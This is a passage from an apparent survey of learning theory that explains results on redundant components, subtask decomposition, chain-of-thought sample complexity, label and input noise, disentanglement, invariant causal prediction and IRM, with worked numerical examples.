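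### Components that must all fail at once

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) compares the two approaches for self-driving cars, where even very rare failures matter. Suppose a system may fail on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A system that fails twice as often as allowed does so about once in $1/(2\varepsilon)$ inputs, so a test on far fewer inputs will usually show no failures and can't distinguish it from an acceptable system. Just checking an end-to-end system therefore takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples, and training it probably takes many more.

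Their way around this is redundancy. Suppose the car is in danger only if three components fail on the same input, and let $z_t$ be the event that component $t$ fails. The probability that all three fail is

$$P[z_1, z_2, z_3] = P[z_1]\;P[z_2\mid z_1]\;P[z_3\mid z_1,z_2].$$

If the failures were independent, this would simply be the product of the three failure rates. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume something weaker, which they call approximate independence. Knowing that the earlier components have failed may raise the chance of the next failure, but by no more than a factor $c$. For $T$ components this gives

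$$P[\text{all fail}] \le c^{\,T}\prod_{t=1}^{T} P[z_t].$$

With three components that each fail about once in a million inputs, and $c = 1.1$, the bound is about $1.33\times10^{-18}$.

Testing each component separately reduces the number of examples needed. If a component makes no mistakes in $m$ random tests, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its failure rate is below $4\ln(1/\delta)/m$. About 16 million tests without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that all three components have failure rates below one in a million. Testing for joint failure directly would take on the order of $10^{18}$ examples.

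The value of $c$ is much harder to test. Checking the second component's failure rate given that the first has failed would require around a million cases in which the first has failed, and so about $10^{12}$ examples. The third component would again require $10^{18}$. The assumption therefore has to come from knowledge of how the components work. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give such an argument for one pair of events. A detector is less likely to miss a car directly ahead than a car somewhere in the scene, because nearby cars are easier to see and unusual vehicles are more often at the side of the road.

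Fog can break the assumption without affecting the separate tests. Suppose three camera-based components each fail on one image in a million, and a tenth of those failures come from fog so thick that it disables all three. Once the first component has failed, the second fails with probability about one in ten, so $c$ is about 100,000. All three fail together on at least one image in ten million, which is about 75 billion times the bound. Replacing one camera with a radar would help, because fog affects radar much less.

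A car has several such groups of components, for example one to avoid vehicles and another to avoid pedestrians. Let $g_j$ be the event that group $j$ fails. As long as all the groups work at least half the time, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show that

$$P[\text{system fails}] \le 2\sum_j P[g_j] + P[\text{system fails}\mid \text{no group fails}].$$

The last term covers whatever the designers left out, such as a burst tyre. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume it is close to zero. Tests of the components can't confirm this, and checking it from final outcomes alone would again take about $1/\varepsilon$ examples.

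### A task that is learnable only in parts

The redundancy argument is mostly about checking a system, whereas *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves a result about learning one. Its main example is parity. The input is a string of $d$ random bits, and the answer depends on whether the number of 1s in a fixed half of the positions, unknown to the learner, is odd or even.

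If $d = 8$ and the relevant positions are 2, 3, 5 and 8, the string 11011001 has 1, 0, 1 and 1 in those positions, so the answer is "odd". A small tree of subtasks gives the same answer. Positions 2 and 3 contain one 1 (odd), positions 5 and 8 contain two (even), and odd plus even is odd. The tree has more levels for longer strings, but each subtask still combines only two earlier results.

Parity is hard to learn as a single task because a rule that uses all the relevant bits except one is right exactly half the time, which is no better than guessing. Gradient descent improves a model by small steps that each reduce the error, and here almost no small step does. A single subtask is easy by comparison because a quadratic formula can compute it. If $s$ is the number of 1s among the subtask's two inputs, then $2(s-1)^2-1$ equals $+1$ when $s$ is even and $-1$ when it is odd.

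Wies and colleagues append the correct subtask answers to each training input and train a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, to predict each answer from what came before. After training, the network uses its own earlier answers instead. They prove that the number of training updates needed is polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Without the subtask answers, the error stays close to 50% unless the number of updates is exponential in $d$. Their bound on updates grows exponentially with the number of inputs each step depends on but only polynomially with the number of steps. Splitting the task reduces the number of inputs per step from $d/2$ to 2.

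They found the same gap with a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. With subtask labels, a model the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018, easily learned parity on 32-bit strings. Without the labels, it had learned nothing after more than 2 million training steps.

The negative half of the parity theorem covers only gradient descent on the full distribution of data. Wies and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent, which uses random samples, can learn parities from a specially constructed starting point. Other algorithms don't need the subtask labels. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so if the final answers are correct, Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving such equations, quickly finds the relevant positions from little more than $d$ examples. The final answers therefore contain enough information to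 find these positions, but that information is hard to extract by gradient descent.

A second, much broader theorem by Wies and colleagues covers any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Such a function breaks down into simple logic gates, and a network can learn it efficiently if the training data include the output of every gate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time learner can learn some of these functions from the final answers alone. However, labelling the gates requires knowing the circuit, and nobody can write one down for a task such as recognising coyotes. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of subtask labels could bring a similar advantage.

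### How errors accumulate

A network that relies on its own earlier answers can be thrown off by one mistake. Wies and colleagues bound the damage with a short lemma:

$$P[\text{final answer wrong}] \le \sum_{t} P[\text{step } t \text{ wrong, given correct earlier answers}].$$

If the network would get every step right when given the correct earlier answers, then all its own answers are correct, including the final one. The final answer can therefore be wrong only if the network would get at least one step wrong even with correct earlier answers. The probability of that is at most the sum of the steps' individual error probabilities.

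The sum can still be large. With 100 independent steps at 99% accuracy, the chance that all are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and the lemma gives a useless upper bound of 100% on the final error. For a 99% chance that all 100 steps are right, each step has to be about 99.99% accurate, unless something corrects mistakes along the way, such as a vote among several attempts at each step.

A wrong step doesn't always produce a wrong answer. In a chain of 100 parity steps that each fail independently 1% of the time, all the steps are right only 37% of the time, but the final answer would be right about 57% of the time because two mistakes cancel. If the errors instead occur together, with every step failing on the same 1% of inputs, the whole chain is right on the other 99%.

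Shared causes of failure have opposite effects in the two designs. Redundant components protect the system only if they rarely fail together, whereas a chain loses the fewest inputs when its steps fail on the same ones. For example, fog that disables everything at once is the worst case for three redundant detectors. In a chain that finds an animal and then names it, the same fog does no more harm than fog that disables only the finding step.

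### Counting examples and labels

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, ask how many fewer examples a learner needs when the intermediate steps are labeled. They study a simplified language model in which a fixed rule takes a string of tokens (the units of text a language model processes) and adds one more. After $T$ rounds, the last token is the answer, and the tokens added along the way form a chain of thought. Suppose that tokens are 0 or 1 and that the rule comes from a class with VC dimension $d$.

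The bounds come from counting how many ways the rules could behave on the training data. If the learner sees the full chains for $m$ examples, only the $mT$ partial strings in those chains matter. By Sauer's lemma, rules from the class can label these strings in at most $(emT/d)^d$ ways. If the learner sees only the final answers, the partial strings are unknown and each input has up to $2^T$ possible continuations, so the bound on the count rises to $(em2^T/d)^d$. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the count, which gives about $d\log T$ with full chains and $dT$ with only final answers.

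Without step labels, the number of examples needed must sometimes grow linearly with $T$. Joshi and colleagues construct classes where, for any learner given fewer than $dT/2$ examples, there is a target on which it has an error of at least 25% with probability at least 0.8.

In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (April 2026), Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran removed the remaining dependence on length for learners that see every step. Their bound instead contains the dual VC dimension $d^*$, which can be exponentially larger than $d$. They also proved that, without step labels, the number of examples needed grows linearly with length only in the worst case. For almost any growth rate between constant and linear, there is a class of rules that requires examples at that rate, so a longer task doesn't necessarily need more data even if the learner sees only the answers.

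*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) followed in July with a sharp bound for learning the whole chain. In November, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the optimal rate for two-token alphabets with a simple method: train several rules, each on a random resample of the data, and choose every token by majority vote. For chains of 1,000 steps and 99% confidence, 18 rules are enough. Most of the rules are right at each step, and the ones that are wrong can change from step to step. A single rule that fits all the training chains would have to be right at every step, which can add a factor of $\log T$.

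The table compares these bounds for a fixed accuracy and confidence, ignoring constants and, for Hanneke and colleagues, some logarithmic factors.

| Labels in training | Result | Examples | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Joshi and colleagues | up to $dT$ | up to $dT$ |
| Every step | Joshi and colleagues | $d\log T$ | $dT\log T$ |
| Every step | Hanneke and colleagues | $d\,d^*$ | $d\,d^*\,T$ |
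| Every step | Altabaa and colleagues | $d$ | $dT$ |

Step labels can reduce the number of examples by a factor of $T$, but each example then needs $T$ labels, as the last column shows. If a person has to write every label, the total number of labels may be no smaller than in the worst case without step labels.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner can succeed with far fewer labels if it chooses which steps to ask about. The result covers computations in which one fixed rule updates a state from each new input, as when adding a long list of numbers modulo 7. The algorithm repeatedly divides long sequences into shorter ones, learns those, and combines the solutions. The number of labels it needs is about $2^{\sqrt{\log T}}$, up to smaller factors in the exponent, and grows more slowly than any fixed power of $T$. Someone must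 be able to supply the correct state at any step on request, and the current state must contain everything relevant about the past.

All of these results rely on every step using the same rule. Joshi and colleagues point out that if each step uses a different rule, the number of examples has to grow linearly with $T$, even if the learner sees the whole chain. A camera-trap system that finds an animal, crops the picture and names the species uses a different rule for each step. With only three steps the linear growth hardly matters, but the large savings for long chains don't carry over to short pipelines like this one.

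Step labels may matter more for computation than for data. Joshi and colleagues analyse rules that compare a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits with a threshold. They don't know whether step labels reduce the number of examples needed to learn these rules, but they prove that a learner with step labels can find the rule in polynomial time by linear programming. Under a standard assumption about the hardness of learning certain circuits, no polynomial-time learner exists without step labels.

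### When a step is harder than the whole

Joshi and colleagues prove with a small example that splitting can also make a task harder. They choose $D$ special strings, all of the same length and all beginning with 1. For every way of assigning a bit to each special string, the class contains a rule that outputs the assigned bits on those strings and 0 on all others. Every rule ignores extra zeros at the front of a string. Learning one step means learning $D$ unrelated bits, so the VC dimension is $D$ and the learner needs on the order of $D$ examples.

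When the rule is applied twice, the first step adds a bit to the end of the special string. The string is then too long to be special, so the second output is 0. Joshi and colleagues also choose special strings that end in 1, so that adding a 0 to an ordinary string can't create one. The two-step answer is therefore always 0, which can be learned without any examples. A learner that had to get the intermediate step right would be solving a hard problem that doesn't affect the final answer.

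Hanneke and colleagues construct a class of infinite VC dimension for which the task is trivial for every even number of steps and unlearnable, even with step labels, for every odd number. They use this example to justify restricting their main theorems to classes of finite VC dimension.

These examples are contrived, but the mistake is easy to make in practice. If biologists only want to know whether a photograph contains an animal, a system that first identifies the species must solve the ferret problem unnecessarily. A subtask simplifies the whole task only if it is easier to learn than that task.

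### Parts that work side by side

A task may also split into parts that don't follow one another, like the species, backgrounds and weather that made 1,500 combinations from only 40 separate values. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, derive a similar saving for a simplified neural network. For an ordinary network, the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the input, roughly the number of directions in which it can vary. For a network made of modules that each receive only a few of these directions as input, the number needed doesn't depend on the input's dimension if the task has the same structure. The proof assumes that the network is a linear function of its parameters, that the modules' outputs add up to the answer, and that the training targets contain no noise.

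The experiments were less clear-cut. On a task made of summed sine waves, a modular network trained in the usual way did worse than an ordinary network. It did better only after Boopathy and colleagues added a procedure that finds, before the main training, which input directions each module should use. Even then, the amount of data needed grew with the dimension, which they attributed to the difficulty of optimising modular networks.

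### What happens when labels are wrong

Nearly all of these learning theorems assume correct labels. Joshi and colleagues, Hanneke and colleagues, Altabaa and colleagues and Rajaraman and colleagues all assume that some rule in the class produces every label in the training data. Joshi and colleagues explicitly leave open the case where no such rule exists. Wies and colleagues train on the true answers to the subtasks. Like the basic VC guarantee, the theorems don't cover distribution shift, except when the learner finds the exact rule. For example, a learner that has identified the right positions for parity will be correct on any string.

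Labelling more steps creates more opportunities for error. If each step label independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 63% of chains with 100 steps contain at least one wrong label. An algorithm that looks for a rule reproducing every chain exactly may find none.

Michael Kearns linked the difficulty of a task to its tolerance of label noise with a model called statistical-query learning (1998). The learner never sees individual examples. It can only ask for averages, such as how often bit 3 matches the label, and receives answers that are accurate to within some tolerance. Averages survive random noise well. Let the labels be $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose each one flips with probability $\eta$ to give a noisy label $\tilde y$. For any function $q$ of the input,

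$$\mathbb{E}[q(x)\,\tilde y] = (1-2\eta)\,\mathbb{E}[q(x)\,y].$$

Dividing by $1-2\eta$ recovers the clean average. Estimating it from noisy labels takes about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many examples, which is about 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels flip and 25 times as many when 40% do. Kearns proved that anything efficiently learnable from such averages is also efficiently learnable from examples with random label noise at any rate below 50%, as *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) recounts.

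Parity is the standard example of a task where learning from averages fails. On random strings, any two different parities agree exactly half the time, so checking one candidate gives no hint about the others. A learner restricted to averages therefore needs exponentially many queries. Gaussian elimination also fails when some labels are wrong, because it adds equations together and their errors accumulate. If 10% of labels are wrong, a sum of 20 of them is wrong 49% of the time.

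In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman gave an algorithm that learns parity from noisy labels in time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ for $n$ bits, slightly faster than exponential. It runs in polynomial time when the parity involves only a small block of the input, which shows that some problems can be learned efficiently from noisy data but not with statistical queries. As of September 2026, nobody knew whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for the full problem.

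Subtask labels, however, make the whole task learnable despite the noise. At the first level of the tree for a 64-bit string, each label gives the parity of some unknown pair of positions, and there are 2,016 possible pairs. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the correct pair agrees with them 90% of the time and every other pair about 50% of the time. By a standard probability bound, about 150 examples are enough to identify the correct pair with 99% confidence. The learner can then compute that subtask's answers itself and move up the tree, using averages in the same way at every level.

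This is the best formal support for the idea that simpler subtasks help with corrupted data, but it applies only to random label noise, not to errors with a pattern. If annotators consistently label one subtask by the wrong pair of positions, the averages will point strongly to that pair, just as the ferret labels point to pet ferrets.

### What happens when inputs are wrong

Now suppose that the learner has found the exact rule for a parity of 50 bits, but each bit it receives in use has flipped with probability 0.01. The answer is right if an even number of the 50 bits have flipped, which happens with probability

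$$\frac{1+(1-2\times0.01)^{50}}{2} \approx 0.68.$$

A perfect parity solver is therefore right only about 68% of the time. The tree of subtasks has the same accuracy, even though every module solves its subtask perfectly. Each first-level answer is right 98% of the time, each second-level answer 96%, and so on down to 68% for the final answer. No method can do better on random strings, because the corrupted string contains no information about whether the number of flips was odd or even.

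The sensitivity comes from the target function. If the task were instead to say whether most of 51 bits are 1s, the answer would still be correct about 95% of the time under the same noise, because a few flips rarely change a majority. Splitting a task makes it easier to learn but doesn't change how sensitive the answer is to its inputs.

Splitting still helps if the training inputs are noisy too. For the whole 50-bit task, flipped inputs have the same effect as wrong labels at a rate of 32%, which makes the parity problem hard again. For a single pair, the equivalent rate is only 2%, so the learner can find the pair easily. It ends up with the correct rule, which is 68% accurate on noisy strings.

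Getting the parity right more than 68% of the time requires extra information about the input. If the system could read every bit three times, with independent errors, and take the majority, each bit would be wrong only about three times in 10,000 and the parity would be right 98.5% of the time. These figures require independent errors, which three photographs taken through the same fog do not have.

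## Proofs about disentanglement, invariance and fast adaptation

The savings from subtasks depend on already knowing the right ones. Disentanglement and IRM must find the parts of a problem from data, which is possible only if the data distinguish those parts from other ways of dividing the problem. Theorists call factors identifiable when all models that perfectly fit the data recover the same factors, apart from harmless differences such as order or units.

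### Unlabelled images do not determine the factors

Suppose two independent factors generate a set of photographs: the size of the animal, $z_1$, and the brightness of the scene, $z_2$. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

These formulas rotate the round cloud of points $(z_1, z_2)$ by 45 degrees. A round cloud keeps its shape when rotated, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same photographs with the same probabilities. But raising the brightness by 1 now raises both $u_1$ and $u_2$ by 0.71, so the rotated code is not disentangled, unlike the original. Yet no collection of photographs is evidence for one code over the other, and FactorVAE's penalty for dependent coordinates is zero for both.

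Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem extends beyond normal distributions to any two or more independent continuous factors. There are infinitely many ways to recode such factors so that every new coordinate depends on every factor while the distribution stays the same. Their construction converts each factor to its percentile, converts the percentiles to normally distributed values, rotates those values, and reverses the conversions.

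*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinite data, so more photographs don't help. Structure in the data might, because the theorem covers arbitrary data, while real images may come from a restricted family of processes. A training method may happen to favour the right code for that family, but someone then has to show that the method's bias matches the data, which the images alone cannot confirm.

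The argument holds for any decoder, including one that adds noise, so it applies to both clean and corrupted images. It uses no task labels, so wrong labels don't affect it.

### Information that rules out the rotated code

One way to rule out the rotated code is to use pairs of images. If two photographs have the same animal size but different brightness, the original code changes in one coordinate and the rotated code changes in both, so a model that has to describe the pair as sharing a coordinate can't use the rotated code.

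Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this in their work on image pairs. They assume unlimited pairs, a smooth and invertible map from factors to images, and a known number of factors that change within each pair. For every factor, there must also be some chance that it is the only one held fixed in both of two randomly chosen pairs. Every model that fits the pairs then gives each factor its own coordinate, though the coordinates may be in any order and on different, even nonlinear, scales.

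Camera-trap frames taken a second apart fail the variety condition, because no two pairs have only the light in common. One could rotate background and light together without changing any pair. These frames can separate the animal's movement from everything else, but separating light from background requires other pairs, such as the same scene at noon and at dusk.

The theorem also covers few kinds of corrupted input. Locatello and colleagues treat noise as one more factor, which must be exactly recoverable from the image. A uniform haze of varying thickness could meet this condition. Fog that hides the animal can't, because it makes the map non-invertible. Independent noise in every pixel can't either, because there would then be more factors than pixels.

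Another source of information is an intervention, which sets a factor from outside. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, assume that each pixel is a polynomial function of the factors and that the autoencoder rebuilds every image exactly. Their proof has two steps:

1. With a polynomial decoder of the right degree, each coordinate of the code must be a weighted sum of the true factors plus a constant. For example, if the true decoder is quadratic and the code were itself quadratic in a factor, the square of the code would have degree four, which is too high to match.
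2. In a dataset where one factor never changes, the learner requires one coordinate of the code to stay constant. A weighted sum can stay constant while the other factors vary freely only if their weights are zero. That coordinate therefore equals the fixed factor, up to shift and scale.

With brightness fixed at 0 in the earlier example, $u_1$ and $u_2$ both still vary with the animal's size, so the rotated code fails the second step. The learner needn't know which factor stayed fixed, and the factors may depend on one another. Selecting photographs with the same background colour from an ordinary collection counts as an intervention here. If the decoder is smooth but not polynomial, recovery is only approximate and needs many datasets per factor, each with a different fixed value. Images must again be rebuilt exactly, which excludes random noise.

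Other results relax different conditions. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) covers two causally related factors without assuming polynomials. It uses one ordinary dataset, plus one dataset per factor where an intervention cuts that factor off from its causes. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) allows every factor in a sequence to change at every step, as long as there are few dependencies between factors over time.

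Identifiability means that the data contain the answer, but ordinary training may still fail to use it. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, generated 40,000 training points from two yes-or-no factors. The factors always had the same value, except in 400 points where an intervention set one of them at random. ERM predicted the other factor with 99.97% accuracy on ordinary data and 58.56% under intervention. Giving the 400 points as much total weight as the rest changed these figures to 93.24% and 68.65%. For linear models, they also derive how large the share of interventional data must be for an added independence requirement to reduce the error.

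### Many tasks that each use few factors

Labels from many tasks can also identify the factors. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) begins with a result that limits what disentanglement can do for sample complexity. Predicting the animal's size takes weights of 1 and 0 on the disentangled code, and 0.71 and −0.71 on the rotated code. If the learner fits these weights by maximum likelihood with no further constraint, both codes give identical predictions from the same training data, so disentangling the code saves no examples.

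The disentangled code has an advantage only if the correct rule has few nonzero weights and the learner prefers such rules. Restricting the number of nonzero weights reduces overfitting for either code, but with the rotated code it may exclude the correct rule. In a simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues, a disentangled code combined with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights did best when only 5% of the features mattered and there were very few examples. With more examples, all the combinations performed about equally well.

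They then reverse the argument. If each of many tasks depends on only a few factors, a learner can search for the encoder that lets every task use as few features as it needs. Predicting size needs two features from the rotated code but only one from the original. With infinitely many tasks whose weights vary enough, the best encoder must be disentangled, up to the order and scale of its features. This guarantee also requires that, for each factor, the tasks that don't use it together use all the others. It fails, for example, if every task that involves brightness also involves size.

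This theorem allows more kinds of corruption than those for pairs and interventions. Labels may be random given the features, as long as the learner's model of that randomness is correct. The factors needn't determine the image or be independent. Consistent mislabeling, such as always calling pet ferrets "black-footed", may amount to just another task for the encoder, but the predictor will learn the wrong name. The proof also requires every task to draw on the same range of possible images, so it doesn't cover a kind of fog absent from training.

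### Invariant causal prediction

IRM has an ancestor with a stronger guarantee. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider measured variables rather than pixels. They assume that some set $S^*$ of variables predicts $Y$ by the same linear rule in every environment, with independent errors whose distribution is also the same everywhere. The direct causes of $Y$ form such a set if no environment interferes with $Y$ itself. Their method tests every subset of the variables for this kind of invariance and keeps only the variables common to all the subsets that pass. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most $\alpha$, then

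$$P[\hat S \subseteq S^*] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof takes one line. The set $S^*$ passes its own test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and when it does, the intersection contains only elements of $S^*$.

Consider a variant of the earlier example in which the variance of $X_1$ is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, while the noise in $Y$ and in $X_2$ has variance 1 in both. There are four subsets to test:

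| Variables used | Best coefficients | Error variance | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2, then 5 | No |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 in both | Yes |
| $X_2$ | 2/3, then 5/6 | 0.67, then 0.83 | No |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | ½ and ½ | ½ in both | Yes |

The two sets that pass have only $X_1$ in common, so the method returns $X_1$, which is the cause. With a single environment, the empty set also passes and the method returns nothing. The method is conservative by design and may miss real causes. Testing every subset also takes a lot of computation, because 20 variables have more than a million subsets.

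Random errors in the numerical labels do no harm here if they have the same distribution in every environment. If one environment has noisier labels than another, the method may reject even the true causes. Measurement noise in the causes can also violate the assumption.

### What IRM guarantees

In the same example, IRM selects a riskier rule, $\tfrac12X_1+\tfrac12X_2$, because it is optimal in both environments and has half the error of the rule that uses $X_1$ alone. If something later fixes $X_2$ at a million, the prediction is off by about half a million. Adding environments that differ only in the variance of $X_1$ wouldn't help, because none of them changes the relation between $Y$ and $X_2$.

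Arjovsky and colleagues therefore need environments that differ in enough ways. In their theorem, the input $X$ has $d$ dimensions and is a linear mixture of invariant and other variables. $Y$ is a linear function of the invariant ones plus noise with mean zero, and $\Phi$ is a linear representation of rank $r$, which means that it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs. If there are more than

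$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments, and they satisfy a condition called linear general position, then any rule that is invariant across them is invariant across all environments. General position rules out cases like the one above, where the environments all vary in the same way. Roughly, each new environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of rules with zero penalty.

With 100 inputs and a representation of rank 10, the theorem requires more than 100 environments. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a linear representation of rank 10 would require more than 165,000 cameras, whereas Beery and colleagues trained on images from ten. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. They were unable to prove a nonlinear version of the theorem.

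The theorem allows noise in $Y$ that averages zero and is independent of the invariant variables. As in invariant causal prediction, this noise may be correlated with the non-invariant variables. It may also vary in size between environments, which invariant causal prediction doesn't allow. In two-class classification, flipping $\pm 1$ labels at random with probability $\eta$ multiplies their average by $1-2\eta$, as in Kearns's model, so equal flip rates preserve invariance. But rates of 5% and 20% in two environments give factors of 0.9 and 0.6, and an invariant feature no longer looks invariant. The theorem also requires that the invariant variables can be recovered exactly from $X$, which excludes noise on them.

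### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses classification with a specified data-generating process. The label is $+1$ or $-1$. The invariant features are normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label in the same way in every environment. Another $d_e$ features, called environmental, have means that depend on the label differently in each environment. The input is an invertible function of all these features, and the learner has infinitely many examples from each environment.

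When the mixture is linear, the solutions that meet IRM's constraint depend on the number of environments $E$. If $E > d_e$, then under mild conditions every nontrivial solution that meets the constraint ignores the environmental features. If $E \le d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some solution that uses those features also meets the constraint and has a lower error than the best invariant rule, so IRM's objective favors it.

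An example with two background features shows why. For label $+1$, suppose their means are $(2,1)$ at one camera and $(1,2)$ at the other, with opposite signs for label $-1$ and all variances equal to 1. Each feature varies between the cameras, but their sum has mean 3 at both. The best weight for the sum is the same in both environments, so IRM can't distinguish it from an invariant feature. Suppose the truly invariant feature has mean 1 and variance 1. It gives 84% accuracy alone, while the best combination with the sum gives 99% at both cameras. At a new camera with background means of $(-2,-1)$, that combination is right only about 7% of the time. A third training camera with means $(1,1)$ would rule it out, because no nonzero weighted sum of the background features has the same mean at all three.

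The problem is worse for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that behaves like the best invariant rule near the training data and like ERM everywhere else. Almost no training examples fall outside the first region, so the difference barely affects the IRMv1 penalty. With 100 environmental features and one choice of the construction's settings, the classifier differs from the invariant rule on fewer than four in a million training examples. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it matches ERM on nearly every example. If the environmental features reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, it is wrong at least 97% of the time, up to a small error term. Corollaries extend these failures to other objectives, including penalties on the variance of the errors like the one in V-REx.

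This proves that a bad solution exists, but it doesn't show that gradient descent on an ordinary neural network would find something so contrived. A network might instead extend the invariant rule smoothly. Still, a low penalty on the training environments doesn't guarantee good performance in a distant one. All these results concern distribution shift. The invariant features may be noisy, but the noise is the same in every environment, and the model doesn't include new corruption at test time or labels that become less reliable at one camera.

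### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Even with suitable environments, the practical penalty, IRMv1, can accept a rule that the full definition of IRM rejects. The full definition requires that no other function of the features would do better in any of the environments, while IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying every output by the same number would do better in one of them.

Suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$, and two clues each predict it. The first clue is wrong 10% of the time in both environments. The second is wrong 10% of the time in the first environment and 20% in the second. Suppose also that a rule's output has the same sign as the first clue, with size 0.956 when the clues agree and 0.294 when they disagree. The best sizes are about 0.976 and 0 in the first environment, and 0.946 and 0.385 in the second, so the rule fails the full definition of invariance. But in each environment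 one output is too large and the other too small, and these errors cancel exactly in the gradient, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero in both.

The rule's squared errors are 0.24 and 0.30, against 0.36 for the best rule that uses only the first clue, so it has a lower IRMv1 loss at every value of $\lambda$. If the second clue is wrong 90% of the time in a new environment, the rule's error rises to 0.76. The sign of its prediction still follows the first clue, so in this example the change harms the model's confidence but not its choice of class.

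Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, proved that the linear form of IRM can miss the natural invariance and do worse than ERM in new environments, on simple problems closely based on the examples that motivated IRM. They also show that IRM can choose a poor predictor even when it captures the right invariance. These failures occur even when the training distributions are known perfectly. Estimating the distributions from samples makes the failures worse, and the paper describes IRM as extremely fragile to sampling.

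### When IRM is worth its examples

Whether IRM is worth the extra difficulty depends on the kind of shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) compares how many examples the two methods need. Under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer for each input doesn't, ERM and IRM approach the same solution and need similar numbers of examples. If the inputs include effects of the label, like $X_2$, or if a hidden variable influences both input and label, ERM approaches the wrong solution no matter how much data it has, while IRM can come close to the right one with a finite sample.

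The proof of the finite-sample guarantee requires the sample to estimate every candidate model's error to within $\nu/2$, and the desired invariant model to pass a slightly relaxed invariance test. IRM then chooses a model whose error is at most $\nu$ above the desired model's. The guarantee therefore still requires enough diverse environments, and it doesn't cover new damage to inputs after training.

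Noise in the training inputs can make ERM rely on a spurious feature. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses ERM for a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights. The data have one invariant and one spurious feature, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ like the label. The invariant feature agrees with the label with probability $(1+\gamma)/2$, and the spurious one does so with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ on average in training. If the invariant feature is perfect, the classifier gives the spurious feature some weight but never makes a mistake because of it. Once noise pushes $\gamma$ below $\rho$, the classifier follows the spurious feature completely.

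In Li's main example, the invariant feature is right 77.5% of the time and the spurious feature 90%. A learner that chooses between them by counting errors becomes more likely to choose the spurious one as data increases; the probability is at least 54% with 100 examples and at least 99% with 600. In a new environment, the spurious feature is still the better choice if it is right 85% of the time, but a classifier that relies on it does worse than guessing if it is right only 35% of the time.

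Li's theorem is unusual in connecting input corruption to distribution shift. If fog obscures the animals in training photographs, a classifier could learn to rely on the background and then fail at a new camera, even in clear weather. The theorem assumes that noise on the two features is independent, and that noise on the invariant feature is equally strong in every environment. It does not cover errors in the labels.

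*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) studies learning from small samples from several environments. It bounds the gap between the error in new environments and the training error by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks with more data and stronger regularisation, meaning a heavier penalty on complicated models, but its proof is flawed because one step multiplies the allowed deviation by the number of examples without scaling the error in the same way. The second term doesn't depend on this step. It is proportional to the average distance between the training and test distributions, and neither more examples from the same environments nor more regularisation reduces it. Corruption counts as one more difference between distributions in this bound, so severe fog makes the second term large.

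### Does the right decomposition adapt faster?

If no fixed rule can withstand every shift, a model might instead relearn the part that changed. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a causal argument for this in 2019, and Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues developed it in a 2021 review of causal representation learning:

1. Separate mechanisms generate the data, each producing one variable from its direct causes.
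2. A distribution shift changes only a few mechanisms.
3. The model has one module for each mechanism.
4. Only a few modules then need to change, so a few examples are enough.

The first premise is substantive only if the mechanisms can change separately. Any joint distribution factors both as $p(a)\,p(b\mid a)$ and as $p(b)\,p(a\mid b)$, and data from one environment fit both equally well.

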